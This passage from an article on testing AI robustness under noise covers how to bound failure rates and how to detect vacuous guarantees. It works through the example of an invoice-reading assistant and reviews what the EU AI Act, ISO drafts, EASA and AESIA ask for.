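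They acknowledge that a limited number of Gaussians can miss the worst distribution, and bound the resulting gap by how badly the mixtures approximate the full family. But if the full family includes noise that always makes the same change, a continuous mixture can't approximate it at all, so the bound on the gap is 100%. The bound also assumes that the search finds the best mixture.

### When a family is easier to defend

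Covering a family of distributions still requires someone to justify the choice of family, whether that means justifying K, the distance and its radius, or the restrictions on the search. Covering a family helps when the evidence supports a limit better than an exact shape. An engineer may not know what share of next year's photographs will be taken at night, but records from several years may show that it has never been more than three times the share in the test. Setting K = 5 leaves a margin above three and turns a tested bound of 0.1% into 0.5%, provided that night photographs themselves stay the same.

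A distance is easier to defend when it measures something people can check, such as the drift in a camera's colour balance between services. Natural shifts between collections of photographs rarely have such a measurement. Choosing a larger family of distributions to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. "Any noise within 16/255" requires no statistics, but it includes the strongest attack within that limit, so a guarantee for it can't be stronger than one for adversarial robustness.

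Sometimes it is enough to test a short list of candidate distributions. If the tester can't distinguish between four noise distributions from repeated measurements, they can bound the failure rate under each at 98.75% confidence, which gives 95% confidence that all four bounds hold. For one base input, a bound of 0.1% then takes about 4,400 draws from each distribution without a failure. This bound also covers every mixture of the four, because a mixture's failure rate is a weighted average of theirs.

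The operator can also enforce some of the limits. If a camera system sends a person every photograph darker than those in the test, it no longer needs a guarantee for automatic answers on such photographs. The specification has to limit these referrals, just as it has to limit refusals.

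## Testing whether the guarantee is empty and writing it down

A guarantee is vacuous if it is true but doesn't rule out anything its user needs it to rule out. Someone deciding whether to accept a guarantee can test for this. Suppose a company scans 40,000 paper invoices a year. Its AI assistant reads the text of each scan and either files the total for payment or refers the invoice to a clerk. Filing a wrong total counts as a failure.

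### A bound too loose for the decision

Before testing, whoever approves the system should write down the highest failure rate they would accept. The company's clerks enter 0.2% of totals wrongly, or about 80 a year, so the company sets the limit at 0.2%. If the bound on the failure rate is above that limit, the company should not approve the system, even if the test produced no failures.

The limit also determines how many draws the test needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.2% takes at least 1,497 draws, and with that many, none can fail. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 10,000 draws, the tester can allow up to 12 failures, and the same system passes 79% of the time. If an attacker can retry, the limit has to cover all the attempts together.

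Bounds from theory can be much looser. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers for a limit on the gap between a model's error rate in development and in operation. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning gives a classic formula for this gap:

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the confidence, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. With d at one million and ten million training examples, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points. No one could approve an aircraft system on that basis. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and points to bounds from a large separate test set as an alternative for now.

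### Noise that misses the real failures

Noise can be so unlike real disturbances that it almost never produces the inputs that cause failures. To check for this, the tester keeps some real failures out of the data used to design the noise, then works out how often the noise would produce each of them.

Suppose the company's old software filed 50 wrong totals because of scanner errors. In 44 cases, a digit had turned into another digit, and in six the decimal point was missing. Noise that only replaces characters can never produce the last six. If the noise covers a share c of real failures, and produces those as often as they occur in deployment, then

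true failure rate = failure rate under the noise / c.

With c = 44/50, a rate of 0.2% under the noise means 0.23% in deployment. Because the sample is small, c could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence. Approval should stop if the bound divided by 0.78 exceeds the limit. The new assistant may also fail in different ways from the old software, so its failures should be added to the held-out set as they occur.

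For images, the tester should compare real and simulated disturbances on features such as their length and their effect on average brightness, because a disturbance can have a high probability density even if the noise model would almost never produce it. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, for example, the passing cloud described earlier is such a disturbance, with a far higher density than a typical draw. If the real disturbances fall outside the range of the simulated ones, the noise model needs to change before anyone approves the system.

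### Noise that is too strong or too weak

Very strong noise can remove the information needed to answer correctly. The human audit described earlier measures how often people can still find the right answer, and a stronger reader, such as a larger model, can serve as a second check. If neither does much better than guessing without seeing the input, we learn almost nothing about the system from the test.

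Very weak noise makes a test repeat the same few inputs. If a scanner misreads one character in 10,000 and an invoice has 300 characters, 97% of the noisy copies are identical to the original. A test with 10,000 draws then includes only about 300 altered invoices. Even if the assistant handles all of them correctly, its failure rate on altered invoices could still be 1%.

The overall bound is valid if the company's scanner is as accurate as the test assumed. The tester should therefore count the altered draws and measure the scanner's error rate on real pages. If the real error rate is higher than the tested one, the system should not be approved. Continuous noise alters every draw, so for images the tester should instead count how often the noise noticeably changes the system's scores.

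### Programs that pass without doing the task

A useful check is to run trivial programs through the same test, such as one that refers every invoice, one that always gives the most common answer, and one that follows a crude rule like filing the last number on the page. If any of them passes, the specification has a gap that someone must close before approval.

The program that refers everything meets the 0.2% limit on wrong totals, so the company adds a second limit of 30% on referrals.

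Rare events cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant has to flag fraudulent invoices, and one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. A program that never flags anything is wrong on only 0.1% of invoices. Separate limits on missed fraud and false alarms would rule out that program.

### A proof about another system

Between the test and deployment, engineers may compress the model, move it to other hardware or edit its instructions. The safest course is to test the final system on the equipment that will run it. If repeating the whole test costs too much, the tester can run both versions on the same fresh noisy inputs and use

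deployed failure rate ≤ tested failure rate + probability that the two outputs differ.

If the outputs agree on 3,000 inputs, the second term is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. Approval should stop if the sum of the two bounds exceeds the limit. This shortcut works poorly for a system that answers partly at random, because even two runs of the same version can differ.

### The invoice assistant from start to finish

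The invented company has 20 regular suppliers and wants both limits to hold for each of them. In each draw, the tester picks one of a supplier's past invoices at random and adds scanner errors to its text. The guarantee therefore holds even for the worst supplier, but only on average over that supplier's invoices.

The tester plans 10,000 draws per supplier and bounds the rates of wrong totals and referrals. For all 40 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound needs 99.875% confidence. At that level, a supplier can have at most seven wrong totals and still pass.

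To set the noise strength, staff compare 2,000 scanned pages with the paper originals and find that the scanner misreads 0.5% of characters. In the first test, the tester replaces each misread character with one of 89 others at random. The worst supplier has three wrong totals, which gives an upper bound of 0.13%. The assistant refers at most 803 of any supplier's 10,000 invoices, which gives an upper bound of 8.9%. Both results are within the limits, so the verdict would be to approve.

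The random replacements don't match the held-out failures. On the pages that staff checked, nine in ten misread digits had become other digits, such as a 1 read as a 7. Only about one in ten randomly replaced digits becomes another digit. The rest become letters or symbols, which the assistant recognizes as errors and refers to a clerk.

The tester repeats the test with the same error rate, but draws the replacements from the recorded errors. The worst supplier now has 27 wrong totals, the bound rises to 0.47%, and the verdict changes to reject. A sweep over other strengths gives these results for the worst supplier:

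| Characters misread | Random replacements: wrong totals | Bound | Verdict | Recorded replacements: wrong totals | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2 | 0.11% | Approve | 13 | 0.28% | Reject |
| 0.5% | 3 | 0.13% | Approve | 27 | 0.47% | Reject |
| 1% | 6 | 0.18% | Approve | 53 | 0.79% | Reject |

Halving or doubling the strength changes neither verdict, but changing the replacements reverses the verdict at every strength. A tester who varied only the strength would have wrongly concluded that the choice of noise hardly mattered.

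All 27 failures come from one supplier, which leaves the net amount and the tax off one invoice in ten. When an invoice includes them, the assistant checks that they add up to the total and refers the invoice if they don't. An average over all the suppliers would have hidden the problem, because 27 failures in 200,000 draws is well within the limit.

The company changes the assistant so that it refers every invoice without these two amounts. Because of the six missing decimal points, the tester adds lost characters to the noise and draws new samples. This time the assistant gets no totals wrong for any supplier, which gives a bound of 0.07%. The highest number of referrals for any supplier is 1,777, which gives a bound of 19%. At a 1% error rate, the assistant still gets no totals wrong, and the bound on referrals is 26%. The program that refers everything exceeds the 30% limit on referrals,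 and the one that files the last number on the page gets many totals wrong. The tester approves the new version of the assistant.

A company that keeps revising and retesting will eventually get a bad version through by luck, so the record should include the versions that failed.

### The written specification

A short form is enough to record the result. For the invoice assistant, it might read:

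| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The assistant files the correct total or refers the invoice, and refers at most 30% |
| System | Version 2, tested on the production server with its current instructions |
| Base inputs | Last year's invoices from 20 named suppliers |
| Noise and its source | Misread and lost characters, drawn from 2,000 pages that staff compared with the originals |
| Strength | Errors in 0.5% of characters; same verdict at 1% |
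| Failure bound | For each supplier, 0.07% wrong totals (limit 0.2%) and 19% referrals (limit 30%) |
| Confidence | 95% for all 40 bounds together; version 1 failed |
| Exclusions | New suppliers, handwritten invoices, stained or torn pages, forged invoices |
| Events that require a new test | A new model, scanner or set of instructions; a new invoice layout; a monthly sample with errors in over 1% of characters |

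The company should fill in the property, the limits and the planned confidence before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. It also has to enforce the exclusions, for example by sending stained pages to a clerk, and to count those pages towards the clerks' workload.

### What official texts ask for

The main official texts on robustness call for developers to consider operating conditions, but leave the choice of perturbation model to them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. The article doesn't specify a failure rate or a noise distribution. It applies from December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety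 law.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act does not define robustness, or the methods for assessing it, precisely enough for developers to show that they comply. The Act leaves the details to technical standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these, and its *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects to be covered. That work is at an early stage. Work on a separate robustness standard began only in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

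ISO/IEC 24029-3, a more detailed draft on statistical methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), requires developers to document the system's domain of use and to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations and keep checking the system in use. The draft recommends a formal description of the perturbations with a justification, but it mentions Gaussian noise, uniform noise and typos only as examples.

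The draft's rule for passing is weak because it counts a system as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold, without allowing for sampling error. By that rule alone, a system with no failures in ten draws would meet a threshold of 0.2%, although the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%.

A companion draft from ISO (2022), on mathematical proofs of robustness, distinguishes two properties that developers often confuse. A system is stable if its output stays the same when the change to the input is only noise, and sensitive if its output responds when the change carries information. Before claiming stability, a developer therefore has to decide which changes leave the correct answer the same.

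EASA's 2024 guidance comes closest to a rule about noise strength. Applicants should use perturbations at a level that represents the system's operating conditions, but the guidance doesn't specify a distribution and leaves applicants to define acceptable results. They should verify stability across all operating conditions, including edge cases, and also test adverse weather, inputs from outside the intended conditions and adversarial inputs.

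It also helps in deciding when to test again. If a developer reuses an approved model for a new application, EASA expects nearly every check to apply again, including those on stability and robustness. If the model moves to a new computing platform, the implementation checks apply again, but most of the checks on the trained model do not. These rules may change, as EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the guidance and detailed specifications in response to the AI Act.

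In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of a system that detects false reports. The developer randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report with words from a general Spanish list and studies how the system responds. AESIA offers this only as an illustration. The perturbation would need the same checks as the invoice noise, because people who write reports rarely swap in random words, and a swap can change what the report alleges.

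Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, reviewed over 400 papers and standards and called for standardized certification procedures or benchmarks. A common noise model would make systems easier to compare. But a standard that prescribed random replacements would not have helped the invoice company, because the assistant passed that test at every strength.
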